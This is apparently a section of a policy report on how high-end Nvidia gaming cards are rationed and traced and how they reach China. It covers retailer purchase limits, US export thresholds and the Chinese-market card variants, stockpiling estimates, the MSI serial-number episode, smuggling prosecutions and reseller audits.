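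Despite its title, the bill's text doesn't mention bots, so it would also apply to a person who got round a limit by hand. The 2021 version covered only automated tools, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2021* (2021). *Stopping Grinch Bots* (2025), a fact sheet from the office of Rep. Paul Tonko, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, argues that retailers' own controls have failed because programmers keep finding ways past them.

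None of the versions has come close to passing. LegiScan's *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2021* (2021) lists that year's Senate bill as dead, and the 2023 House version never got past a subcommittee. Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the current bills on 17 December 2025. PolicySoup's *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2025* (2025) listed the House bill as still in committee in August 2026, and both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

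Even if it passed, the bill would have little effect on where cards end up. It covers websites, so it would not apply to someone paid to stand outside a Best Buy. It also would not require a shop to set a limit or record who bought which card.

### Fairness and its price

Supporters of purchase limits want more people to have a chance at a card, and they are right that a limit makes hoarding more expensive. A one-card limit makes little difference to someone who wants one card, but someone who wants fifty has to wait in line, or pay someone else to wait, fifty times. Driscoll estimated that a casual reseller who bought an RTX 3080 at list price would break even at $869, which means a profit of $431 at the median resale price of $1,300. If a shop gives out tickets on a first-come basis, a scalper could pay someone almost $431 to wait in line and still profit. If the shop holds a draw instead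 and one entrant in ten wins, the same wait is worth only about $43 to the scalper.

The main objection to the limits is that they don't remove the cause of scalping. When a shop charges $699 for a card that sells for $1,300 elsewhere, any buyer can profit by reselling it. A higher shop price would remove most of that profit, but the shop or manufacturer would collect the difference, and gamers who could not afford $1,300 would still go without. A limit at least lets some of them buy a card at the lower price.

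The limits also take up honest customers' time. Micro Center's stores did not announce deliveries in advance, so people drove for hours without knowing whether there would be a draw. One had driven eight hours to a store in Westmont, Illinois, and arrived on the first day of the new system. Others complained in Micro Center's *Random Selection Process and FAQ* that a draw on weekday mornings shut out anyone with an ordinary job. One regular on the forum gave up after five trips to a store, tried Newegg's lottery and finally bought a card on eBay. Customers repeatedly suggested an online draw with a day or more to collect the card. This would have avoided some of these problems, and a strict check of identity documents at collection would have kept most of the protection against scalpers. Staff objected that more time would also make it easier for scalpers to get round the system.

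### What the limits left on file

A one-card limit made it harder to assemble a large AI cluster from a single shop. A household that won a card at Micro Center every 30 days would have needed about eight years to collect the 96 RTX 5090s that the Tsinghua researchers used. But a buyer could also go to Best Buy, Newegg and EVGA, because each seller counted only its own sales. A forum user who collected EVGA's answers about its queue noted that a card from Newegg did not affect a customer's place in line, even if the customer had registered it with EVGA. The limits also applied mainly to consumer sales. Under current rules, for example, the Newegg Shuffle is not available on Newegg's separate site for business customers.

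The sellers could not easily have combined their records. EVGA identified customers by email address, Micro Center by identity document and household, and Best Buy's tickets required no name. Sellers can enforce a 30-day limit without recording serial numbers, and Micro Center's staff did not mention any when they described checking identity documents and past purchases. Without those numbers, even a list of verified customers can't show who bought a card that turns up abroad. If a hired line-stander bought the card using a valid licence, the record leads only to that straw buyer. Micro Center's 2026 no-export declaration builds on these counter checks for a different purpose.

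EVGA came closest to keeping a useful record, almost by accident. In January 2022 it began ranking people in its queue by a loyalty score, which they could raise by registering the EVGA products they owned. For most products, customers had to upload an invoice, and if several people registered the same serial number, only the first to provide an invoice received the points. EVGA thus linked a serial number, a proof of purchase and the original buyer's account, and customers cooperated because it helped them get another card. But the scheme covered only people who wanted a better place in the queue, and EVGA stopped making graphics cards later that year.

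## Export rules reach a gaming card, 2023 and 2024

Until November 2023, a seller could ship an RTX 4090 to an ordinary customer in China without asking the US government. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, announced new limits on AI chips that would take effect on 17 November. The RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card on the market, exceeded them. From then on, it mattered legally where the card ended up. Shops had not needed to know this to enforce purchase limits.

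In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed in an SEC filing that the US government had prohibited it from exporting two data-centre chips, the A100 and H100, to mainland China. That October BIS issued a general rule that required a licence for China only if a chip combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS then dropped connection speed as a criterion and instead considered a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. The RTX 4090's slow connections, which had kept it out of the 2022 rule, no longer exempted it.

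### What the threshold covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP measures how many operations a chip can perform per second, with more weight for operations on longer numbers. A chip that reaches 4,800 falls under the rule whatever its purpose. Below that figure, the intended market decides:

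| | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP below 4,800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designed or marketed for data centres | Needs a licence for China | May need a licence or advance notice, depending on TPP and performance density |
| Any other chip, including gaming chips | Needs a licence for China unless BIS allows an exception | Needs no licence under this rule |

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers getting round the threshold with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from this test. The RTX 4090D, a slower version of the RTX 4090 that Nvidia made for China, has a density of about 7.7. A data-centre chip with the same TPP would need a licence at a density of 5.92 or more, so Nvidia could sell the 4090D in China only because it was a gaming card.

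That status depends on how Nvidia designs and advertises the chip, regardless of how the buyer uses it. Nvidia's driver licence, which bans data-centre use, probably helps support the classification. BIS seemed unsure where to draw the line and asked the public how to define these chips more precisely.

The threshold also applies to each chip separately, so this rule sets no limit on how many RTX 4090Ds a Chinese buyer may import. A thousand of them have about as much peak computing power as 890 RTX 4090s.

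### An exception with a 25-day wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for gaming chips above the threshold. An exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment to China and supply the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density and documents showing how the maker markets it. BIS then confirms that the exporter can use the exception or tells it to apply for a licence. One notice can cover repeated shipments to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value, according to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. BIS would therefore learn how many gaming cards were going to each end user, which is more than Nvidia usually knows.

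Without the exception, an exporter had to apply for a licence that BIS would normally refuse. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, so it evidently meant exporters to use the exception. But the RTX 4090 did not return to Chinese shops. The law generally stops BIS from publishing details of individual export filings, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS rejected a notice from Nvidia or Nvidia never filed one.

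The rule also covers dozens of other countries that the United States considers a security or proliferation risk, including Vietnam. An exporter could use the exception for most of them without notifying BIS, and in April 2024 BIS gave this arrangement its own name, Advanced Computing Authorized. The arrangement requires a written purchase order and is unavailable to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the cards are going to a branch elsewhere.

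### Working out a card's TPP

The formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Speeds on manufacturers' data sheets already include this doubling, so a calculation that starts from them leaves out the 2. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) describes the calculation as doubling the card's top speed, which would wrongly put the RTX 4090D at more than 9,000 if applied to a data-sheet figure.

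Nvidia's headline "AI TOPS" figures need a further correction. They assume that half of the numbers in a table are zeros that the chip can skip, which doubles its apparent speed. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut, so the advertised figure has to come down by half. For the RTX 4090, Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Half of that is 660.5, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 5,284. The same calculation works for the other cards, although Nvidia quotes the RTX 50 series at 4 bits:

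| Card | Advertised AI TOPS | Without skipped zeros | Bit length | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 660.5 | 8 | 5,284 | 10% over |
| RTX 4090D | 1,177 | 588.5 | 8 | 4,708 | 2% under |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 40% over |
| RTX 5090D | 2,375 | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | 1% under |
| RTX 5080 | 1,801 | 900.5 | 4 | 3,602 | 25% under |

The Tsinghua researchers listed the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed as 209.5 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 3,352. That speed is for the more precise mode of arithmetic, in which Nvidia limits the card to half speed. At full speed, the card performs 419 trillion operations per second, which again gives a TPP of 6,704 (419 × 16). BIS uses the highest value a chip can reach in any mode, so Nvidia's limit doesn't bring the card under the threshold.

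### The cards Nvidia made for China

Nvidia gave the RTX 4090D about a tenth fewer cores than the RTX 4090, just enough to bring it under the threshold of 4,800. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had said of chips redesigned around a particular limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In April 2024 PC Gamer reported that a new BIS document would block the RTX 4090D too, but withdrew the claim after Nvidia explained that the document concerned whole computer systems and had changed nothing.

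Nvidia's next-generation card for China, the RTX 5090D, kept the RTX 5090's gaming hardware but cut its AI speed by 29%. It went on sale in January 2025 and was sold for about three months. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. TweakTown's *AIB partners told by NVIDIA to stop selling GeForce RTX 5090D* reported that Nvidia had asked its board partners to suspend sales of the RTX 5090D as a precaution, and a later report described the suspension as a full sales ban.

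The RTX 5090D's TPP was still under 4,800, so the likely problem was memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Nvidia told investors that the H20 requirement also covered chips with similar memory or connection speeds. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* lists memory bandwidth and power draw among the limits that keep out the RTX 5090, but the 2023 rule sets no limit on either. The government imposed the 2025 requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, so a distributor could not find the exact limit in the published regulations.

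Nvidia's next card, the RTX 5090D V2, also suggests that memory was the issue. It has 24 GB instead of 32 GB and a narrower memory bus, according to Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2*. The Russian review *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026) found it about 5% slower than the RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions and noticeably limited only in AI work. Even this limit may be temporary, since Wccftech mentions reports of AI firms refitting the V2 with 48 GB.

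The V2 went on sale in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* relays a Financial Times report, based on a document and two people with knowledge of the matter, that Chinese customs added the card to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026. The Hong Kong website HKEPC separately reported that manufacturers had received notices from customs. But Mujtaba (2026), reporting from a trade show in June in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, wrote that the Chinese board partner Colorful denied any such decision and said it was still making and selling the card. Colorful may have been using processors that were already in the country. The evidence for an import ban is fairly strong, but the card was clearly still available.

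As of December 2026, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are the GeForce cards that exceed the TPP threshold and need a licence for export to China, unless BIS allows the exception. The RTX 5080 and slower cards do not exceed the threshold or need a licence. The original RTX 5090D is also under the threshold, but its status is uncertain because of the 2025 restriction.

A licence for an RTX 5090 may have become easier to get. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse applications for certain chips and began to judge them case by case. The ceilings are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, both far above the RTX 5090's (BIS, 2026). But the exporter has to certify, among other things, that there is enough supply in the United States, which would be hard to argue for the RTX 5090 because its American prices had risen so far by September.

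### Selling is not exporting

BIS's authority comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports from the United States and re-exports between other countries. A shop in Ohio normally needs no licence to sell an RTX 5090, or a hundred of them, to someone in Ohio, because nothing is exported. A sale within Taiwan normally needs none either. Sending the card to China does require a licence, whether the trader is in Taipei or Los Angeles, because the EAR also cover American goods abroad and many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Once a card is in China, local traders can sell it openly. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) notes that the trade the US government calls a black market is an ordinary market in China.

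The shop can still break the law, because the EAR prohibit selling goods with knowledge that an export violation is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which the authorities can infer from a seller's deliberate disregard of the facts. If the customer in Ohio mentions a cousin in Shenzhen who will use the card in a server, the shop can't safely complete the sale. A shop that hears and sees nothing suspicious has probably done nothing wrong, even if the card is in Shenzhen a week later.

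This gives an honest seller a reason to pay attention, but it can also discourage questions, because a shop that asks every customer about exports will sometimes lose a sale because of the answer. BIS's guidance warns companies against deliberately avoiding information and lists red flags. However, the five red flags in the October 2023 rule all concern chip factories, supercomputers or companies that work with them. They would not help a distributor judge an order for forty RTX 4090s, and BIS did not publish guidance aimed at the diversion of AI chips until May 2025.

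The law also requires far better records of exports than of domestic sales. Someone who lawfully ships an RTX 4090 to China must report the shipment electronically, whatever its value, and state the chip's export classification on the invoice. A smuggler won't report it, and the Ohio sale leaves only the shop's usual receipt.

### Stockpiles and complete PCs

BIS had defended the speed of its 2022 rule by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment. It gave a month's notice before restricting the RTX 4090, and reports of stockpiling soon followed.

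The best-known report rests on photographs that an X user posted of Vietnamese traders with piles of RTX 4090s, supposedly bound for China. In *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms*, Laird found the claim believable but could not confirm the pictures or the destination. Even if the pictures were genuine and the cards were going to China, the traders could have shipped them before 17 November without breaking the new rule.

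The prices Laird cited were better evidence of a rush. Newegg's cheapest RTX 4090 cost $1,999, a quarter more than the $1,599 at which the card had been easy to find before the announcement. Laird attributed the increase to Chinese buyers, who probably were the main cause. But speculators, or American gamers who bought early because they expected a shortage, could also have raised the price.

By 2024 some shops in Asia had stopped selling the RTX 4090 on its own because they believed scalpers were buying it for China. A customer in Taiwan reportedly bought 20 complete PCs instead, at about $4,450 each, to take out the cards. If the remaining parts of each PC sold for $1,500, the buyer had to sell each card for almost $3,000 to break even. Thubron reported the story in *People are buying pre-built PCs to sell scavenged RTX 4090 cards*, citing the Chinese website MyDrivers, which had it from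 a single Taiwanese business. The story is plausible, but nobody traced the 20 cards to China, and one order is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

The story shows how little a shop can do by changing what it sells. Selling cards only in complete PCs made each card more expensive for the trader, but probably also harder to trace. The trader could have bought the PCs legally, but sending them whole to China would have required a licence, just like sending the cards alone, because the 2023 rule also covers computers that contain a restricted chip.

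### How much could gaming cards add up to?

The reports involved anything from 20 cards to a few thousand. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, asked how many China could collect if it made a serious effort. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* combines simulations of stockpiling up to 2035 with a review of the technical literature and interviews with specialists in distributed computing. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how freely Chinese buyers can get the cards:

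| Scenario | How China gets the cards | IAPS's view of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept modest enough not to provoke tighter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible because BIS would react, but useful as an upper bound |
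| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, supplemented by smuggling | Shows what better policy and enforcement could achieve |

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. A stockpile of one million would shrink to roughly 320,000, still more than 3,000 times as many cards as the Tsinghua group used.

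High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips, and IAPS estimated that they offered three to six times as much theoretical computing per dollar. The Tsinghua comparison with the H200 gave a slightly lower figure, 2.7 times. But IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. It thought engineers could overcome the other obstacles, such as Nvidia's drivers and the cards' bulky shape, with considerable effort.

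The whole stockpile would probably provide no more than about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China was likely to make itself. IAPS thought the stockpile would be enough to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much computing power as it expected GPT-5 to need, but not to keep up with the leading American companies. It also expected Chinese chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. If China could make plenty of these chips and develop good software for them, it would have little reason to collect gaming cards for long.

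This is a good argument against treating gaming cards as the main gap in the controls, but a weaker reason to ignore them. A fifth of a large total is still a lot of computing, and a university or small company may not be able to get Chinese chips. Some Chinese users have looked at much less promising hardware. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested whether a discarded mining processor could run AI models, partly to relieve shortages caused by the export controls.

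### What IAPS wanted sellers to do

IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for the time being, because chip designers could exploit any technical definition yet proposed. It wanted BIS to monitor where gaming cards went, deny the licence exception for future cards well suited to large AI projects, and deny it to blacklisted organisations and their close associates. The regulations already barred exporters from using the exception for most blacklisted organisations, so the new part was the associates. IAPS also asked Congress to make clear that BIS could restrict gaming cards, and to raise the agency's budget from $191 million to the $223 million BIS had requested.

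The proposal closest to a customer check would have BIS require "robust due diligence" from exporters as a condition of the exception. Because a handful of American companies dominate the market, IAPS hoped they could spot many more smuggling attempts. But the condition would bind only companies that relied on the exception, so it could cover a shipment to a distributor in Vietnam but not a sale to a trader in Texas, who needs no exception to buy a card.

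IAPS separately advised manufacturers to avoid exporting high-end gaming cards to distributors if there was a reasonable risk that the cards would end up in a data centre. It also advised them to void the warranty and refuse support if they suspected such use in a country of concern, and to make gaming cards technically more distinct from data-centre chips. The advice on distributors is the most useful because it applies before the manufacturer ships the card, but the manufacturer would need to know who the distributor's customers were. Voiding the warranty would do little to deter a workshop that had already taken the card apart to add memory.

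### Assumptions that no longer hold

IAPS's baseline and massive-investment scenarios both rely on legal imports, which have become much harder. The United States stopped exports of the RTX 5090D to China in 2025, and China appears to have blocked its successor. IAPS expected American policy to be the main limit on Chinese purchases and did not build its scenarios around the Chinese government rejecting Nvidia's products. In September 2025, Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* reported that Beijing had barred the country's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

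American policy on data-centre chips has moved in the opposite direction. The January 2026 rule made licences available in principle for the H200, and a Chinese company that could buy H200s would have much less use for gaming cards. In May, however, Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing was still refusing to approve purchases, so grey-market gaming cards may have remained attractive to companies that could not get enough Chinese chips.

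IAPS knew that Chinese workshops were refitting gaming cards for AI, but the refitted cards have since become more capable. In September 2026 a seller on Alibaba offered RTX 5090s with 96 GB of memory for under $4,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. Nvidia's own workstation card has the same amount. The listing doesn't prove that the seller could deliver many of them or that they worked reliably. If both are true, limited memory is no longer a main reason to prefer a data-centre chip, though the connections between gaming cards are still slow.

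IAPS's comparison with GPT-5 is also out of date, because OpenAI has replaced that model, released in August 2025, with stronger ones. Higher card prices have reduced the cost advantage. Nobody has properly tested IAPS's estimate of what better enforcement could achieve, because there is no published count of the restricted gaming cards that reach China.

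## Cards surface in China: serial numbers, warranties and reseller audits, 2024 to 2025

In autumn 2025 a Reddit user posted a photograph of pallets of new MSI RTX 5090s and said they were in China. The German report *MSI*, from heise online, counted five pallets. TweakTown's *MSI denies involvement after a shipment of its GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs* identified two models, the Ventus 3X and the Gaming Trio, and estimated that there were hundreds of cards. The pallets stood unattended in a street at an unspecified location, according to Tom's Hardware's *MSI fervently denies RTX 5090 sales in China*.

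The photograph alone doesn't prove much, since nobody established where or when the user took it. MSI replied within about three days, complaining of "online rumors" and urging journalists to check their facts. But MSI did not deny that the picture was authentic, as heise online pointed out.

### MSI's explanation

MSI said it had never officially sold the RTX 5090 in China, where it offered only the RTX 5090D and 5090D V2. It sold the RTX 5090 in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Asia-Pacific region. Any RTX 5090 in China therefore had to be a parallel import, a genuine product brought in without the maker's permission. MSI could conclude this from its sales policy without investigating.

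MSI also said its "global serial-number tracking" showed that the cards "mainly originate from overseas retail markets", and that unauthorised distributors or resellers had imported them. To find this out, MSI would have needed the serial numbers of at least some cards in China. It could have got them from owners who asked for repairs or from labels on cards for sale, but it did not explain how it got them, how many it had or which sellers they were linked to. It also did not say that it had traced the cards in the photograph, and may have meant RTX 5090s in China generally.

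Retail purchases are hard to square with five pallets of cards. Someone buying one card at a time would have had to visit a great many shops and then restack the boxes on pallets. It seems more likely that a business abroad bought them by the carton, perhaps from a shop that also sells to companies. MSI had an interest in blaming retail, because a leak from a distributor would have been a failure by a company MSI had authorised.

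Tom's Hardware noted that a significant portion of MSI's production facilities are in mainland China, so cards could in principle also disappear from a factory. There is no evidence that this happened. MSI could check, because a stolen card would appear in its production records but not in its records of shipments to distributors. It could have settled the question by publishing how many of the serial numbers matched a shipment.

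MSI promised to improve "channel management and product traceability" and to take further measures if necessary. It did not name a distributor or announce any penalties, and Tom's Hardware found no mention of an active investigation.

### What a serial number can reveal

Suppose an MSI employee finds a boxed RTX 5090 in a Shenzhen shop and copies down its serial number. MSI can look up the distributor that received the card, its first authorised customer, without asking anyone else. After that it depends on the records and cooperation of other companies:

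| Question | Who may be able to answer | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What model is it, and when did MSI make it? | MSI | Someone has replaced the label |
| Which distributor received it? | MSI | The card disappeared before MSI sold it |
| Which shop or PC builder bought it? | The distributor | The warehouse did not scan the box |
| Who bought it from the shop? | The shop | The shop did not scan the box, or the customer was a straw buyer |
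| Who has owned it since? | Usually nobody | Private sales leave no record of the number |
| Does it still have its original processor? | MSI, if it recorded which processor went on which board | The card no longer runs, so nobody can read the processor's electronic identifier |

A single serial number can identify at best one buyer, who may have resold the card innocently. A large set of numbers is more useful. If 70 out of 100 cards found in Shenzhen had gone to the same distributor in the same month, the obvious place to start investigating would be that distributor or one of its large customers. If the 100 cards had come from 60 shops in a dozen countries, straw buyers or small traders would be more likely. MSI's word "mainly" suggests it had enough numbers to see some pattern.

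In Bangladesh, shoppers can do part of this check themselves by entering the serial number printed on a box into MSI's *Official Product Serial Number Validation* page, which shows whether an authorised distributor imported the product into that country. MSI warns that its regional import records may be incomplete at the time of a query, that a valid number doesn't guarantee an untampered product, and that the system can't detect every relabelled box. It also prohibits bulk queries, so a journalist could not use the page to check the stock of a whole market. MSI may log every query, and could use the rejected numbers to identify products on sale outside their intended region.

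Serial numbers work better against theft than against resale to China. After thieves took several shipments from a warehouse in Los Angeles, MSI told buyers how to check their products' serial numbers and refused to register the stolen products or honour their warranties. MSI could do this because it knew which products were missing. When a trader buys a card normally and then sends it to China, the shop records an ordinary sale, and nobody has a reason to look up the serial number until the card is found there.

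### When the processor leaves the board

The serial number is printed on the box and the board, but an AI user mainly wants the processor and memory, which can be removed and shipped separately. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua reported that an Amazon customer in France received an RTX 5090 in perfect packaging with its processor and memory chips missing. According to the site, thieves probably took the parts before the card reached Amazon's warehouse. A serial number lookup like MSI's would place such a card in France, even if its processor were elsewhere.

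In China, moving processors between boards is a regular trade. The hardware channel Gamers Nexus filmed parts of it for a documentary released in August 2025. *Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China* (Law, 2025) describes shops that salvage working RTX 5090 processors from broken boards and fit some cards with extra memory. Other shops strip gaming cards and sell the parts to AI start-ups and research labs. Workshops had already been rebuilding RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. An RTX 5090 rebuilt this way may have a board from one card and a processor from another, so its printed serial number would lead to the wrong sale.

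The processor's electronic identifier would still be correct. An investigator could read it by running the card, and MSI could then look up the original serial number if it had recorded both numbers together at the factory. Otherwise, the identifier could at best lead the investigator to Nvidia and the board partner that bought the processor.

Gamers Nexus found middlemen in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Singapore and the United States. Its founder, Steve Burke, bought an RTX 5090 at a Shenzhen middleman's office and left with it. This is good evidence that a buyer with the right contact could get the card, but one purchase can't show how many were available. Some people in the trade told Burke that Nvidia was turning a blind eye. They were well placed to know how easily cards reached them, but not what Nvidia knew.

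### What refusing a warranty does

MSI mainly penalises the owners of cards from unauthorised sellers, by refusing them warranty cover, repairs and technical support in China. This probably lowers the cards' value only slightly. If one card in 50 fails during the warranty period, losing cover on a $5,000 card costs the owner $100 on average. A company with 96 cards would expect about two failures and could budget for them. The refusal is harder on a gamer with a single card, who might lose the full $5,000 and may have bought the card second-hand without knowing where it came from.

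The local repair trade reduces the effect further, because a workshop that can move an RTX 5090 processor to a new board can also fix many faults that would otherwise need a warranty claim.

MSI also gets less information if it refuses repairs, because fewer owners will ask for one if they know they will be turned away. An owner who asks has to identify the card and may provide an invoice, which could show who sold it in China. MSI could still collect the serial number and any invoice before refusing the repair, but it has not said whether it does.

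### Japanese shops and foreign buyers

If MSI is right about overseas retail markets, it makes sense for shops to restrict sales. Some in Japan tried this in the spring of 2025, about four months after the RTX 50 launch. According to TechSpot, which cited posts on the Chinese network Weibo and a report by Sina Finance, shops first stopped offering tourists tax-free sales of the most sought-after cards. A shop in Nipponbashi, an electronics district of Osaka, then reportedly put up a sign in Chinese saying it would not sell the RTX 5090 or 5080 for use abroad.

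Withdrawing the exemption from Japan's 10% consumption tax raised a foreign trader's cost by a tenth, which was small compared with the premiums people were paying at the time. In March a Micro Center store in Dallas had sold out of RTX 5090s almost instantly at an 85% markup, according to TechSpot. Sina reports that shops went on to refuse sales, which suggests they also thought the added tax was too small to deter traders.

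Withdrawing the tax exemption may even have made exports harder to trace. A tax-free customer in Japan has to show a passport and take the goods out of the country, so the shop knows who is exporting the card. A tourist who pays the tax can buy one without showing a passport.

The Osaka sign covered the RTX 5080, which doesn't need a US licence for China, so the shop was probably trying to keep scarce cards for local customers. Demand in Japan was intense. When the chain PC Koubou held a lottery for the new cards, people climbed the fence of a neighbouring kindergarten and destroyed a sign.

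There is no good evidence that either measure reduced exports. Nobody published sales to tourists before and after the change, and the evidence for the refusal is a photograph of one shop's sign. TechSpot questioned how shops would keep cards in Japan, because a resident could buy one and hand it to a tourist outside.

### The ALX Solutions case

American prosecutors have brought at least one case in which gaming cards were allegedly among the smuggled goods. In August 2025 they charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions near Los Angeles, with violating the Export Control Reform Act. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that they knowingly exported AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

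Much of the evidence came from comparing shipments with payments. ALX had sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but according to the complaint none of these supposed customers paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Prosecutors said a shipment in December 2024 had a false label and contained processors that needed a licence for export to China. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that US customs checked that shipment and that its contents included Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip and the RTX 4090. Investigators also searched ALX's office and seized both defendants' phones, which they said contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

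RTX 4090s were probably a small part of the business by value. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention them and is mainly about a chip "designed specifically for AI applications". The BBC also reports a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million in connection with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. The invoice was much more likely for servers, since that amount would have bought almost 18,000 RTX 4090s at the launch price. The dates also matter, because the RTX 4090 did not need a licence for ordinary customers in China until November 2023.

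The Justice Department's description of the case doesn't mention tracing serial numbers. As in the case against Greg Lui, the most revealing records were the company's own accounts, which suppliers don't normally see.

The court released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a hearing on whether to keep Yang in custody. At least one of them has probably since been convicted. In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). On 12 June a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). The link to the ALX case is an inference from the place, the charge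 and the sum, which would fit either defendant. The other defendant's fate is unclear.

### How a reseller audit works

A manufacturer can use an audit to look for missing products before they turn up abroad, but it needs a contractual right to inspect. Nvidia has a contract with MSI, MSI with a distributor, and the distributor with a shop, so Nvidia's auditors could enter the shop's stockroom only if each contract passed on that right. Nvidia and MSI have some leverage because they can send fewer scarce cards to a company that refuses an audit. A government investigator can demand records at home but usually needs the other country's cooperation abroad.

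The auditor compares the reseller's stock, invoices and serial numbers with the supplier's shipping list. A gap may mean theft, a clerical error or an unrecorded sale. However, a reseller can divert cards and still have accurate books. If it sells 200 to a front company and issues a proper invoice, the totals and serial numbers will match. The auditor therefore has to pick some of the invoices and find out whether the customers exist, what they do and whether they still have the cards. An invoice address may not help much. Heise online reports that Nvidia bills more than a fifth of its revenue to companies in Singapore because customers centralise their invoices there. Nvidia says customers based in the United States placed the orders behind over 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there.

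An announced visit gives the reseller time to prepare its records and have the right staff there, which makes the count quicker and more complete. It also gives a dishonest reseller time to borrow stock or invent paperwork. A surprise visit reduces that risk, but the auditor may find the manager away or the storeroom locked. The contract must also allow surprise visits, and a customer further down the chain may not have signed one that does. One compromise is to announce the visit but wait until arrival to choose which serial numbers to inspect.

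### Servers are easier to count than gaming cards

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia had asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia who had bought its data-centre products. The server makers had sold the equipment and knew where it was supposed to be, so they were better placed than Nvidia to do this. But they had a reason to be lenient with customers who bought a lot of servers.

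A later criminal case shows how such checks can fail. In 2026 the Justice Department charged three people linked to Supermicro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that the scheme used false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". Prosecutors say the three sold servers worth billions of dollars through a company in Southeast Asia. One of them, Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). If the allegations against Liaw are true, the seller's spot checks could have depended on people involved in the scheme.

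An inspector who knows to look for dummies can do much better, because servers are big and concentrated in a few buildings. Suppose a customer should have 1,000 servers with eight processors each, and 50 of the servers are missing or fake. An inspector who chooses 60 serial numbers at random and tests those machines properly has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 50. Visiting a single building can therefore be a useful check on 8,000 processors. The inspector can switch on a suspicious server and see whether it has the right processors.

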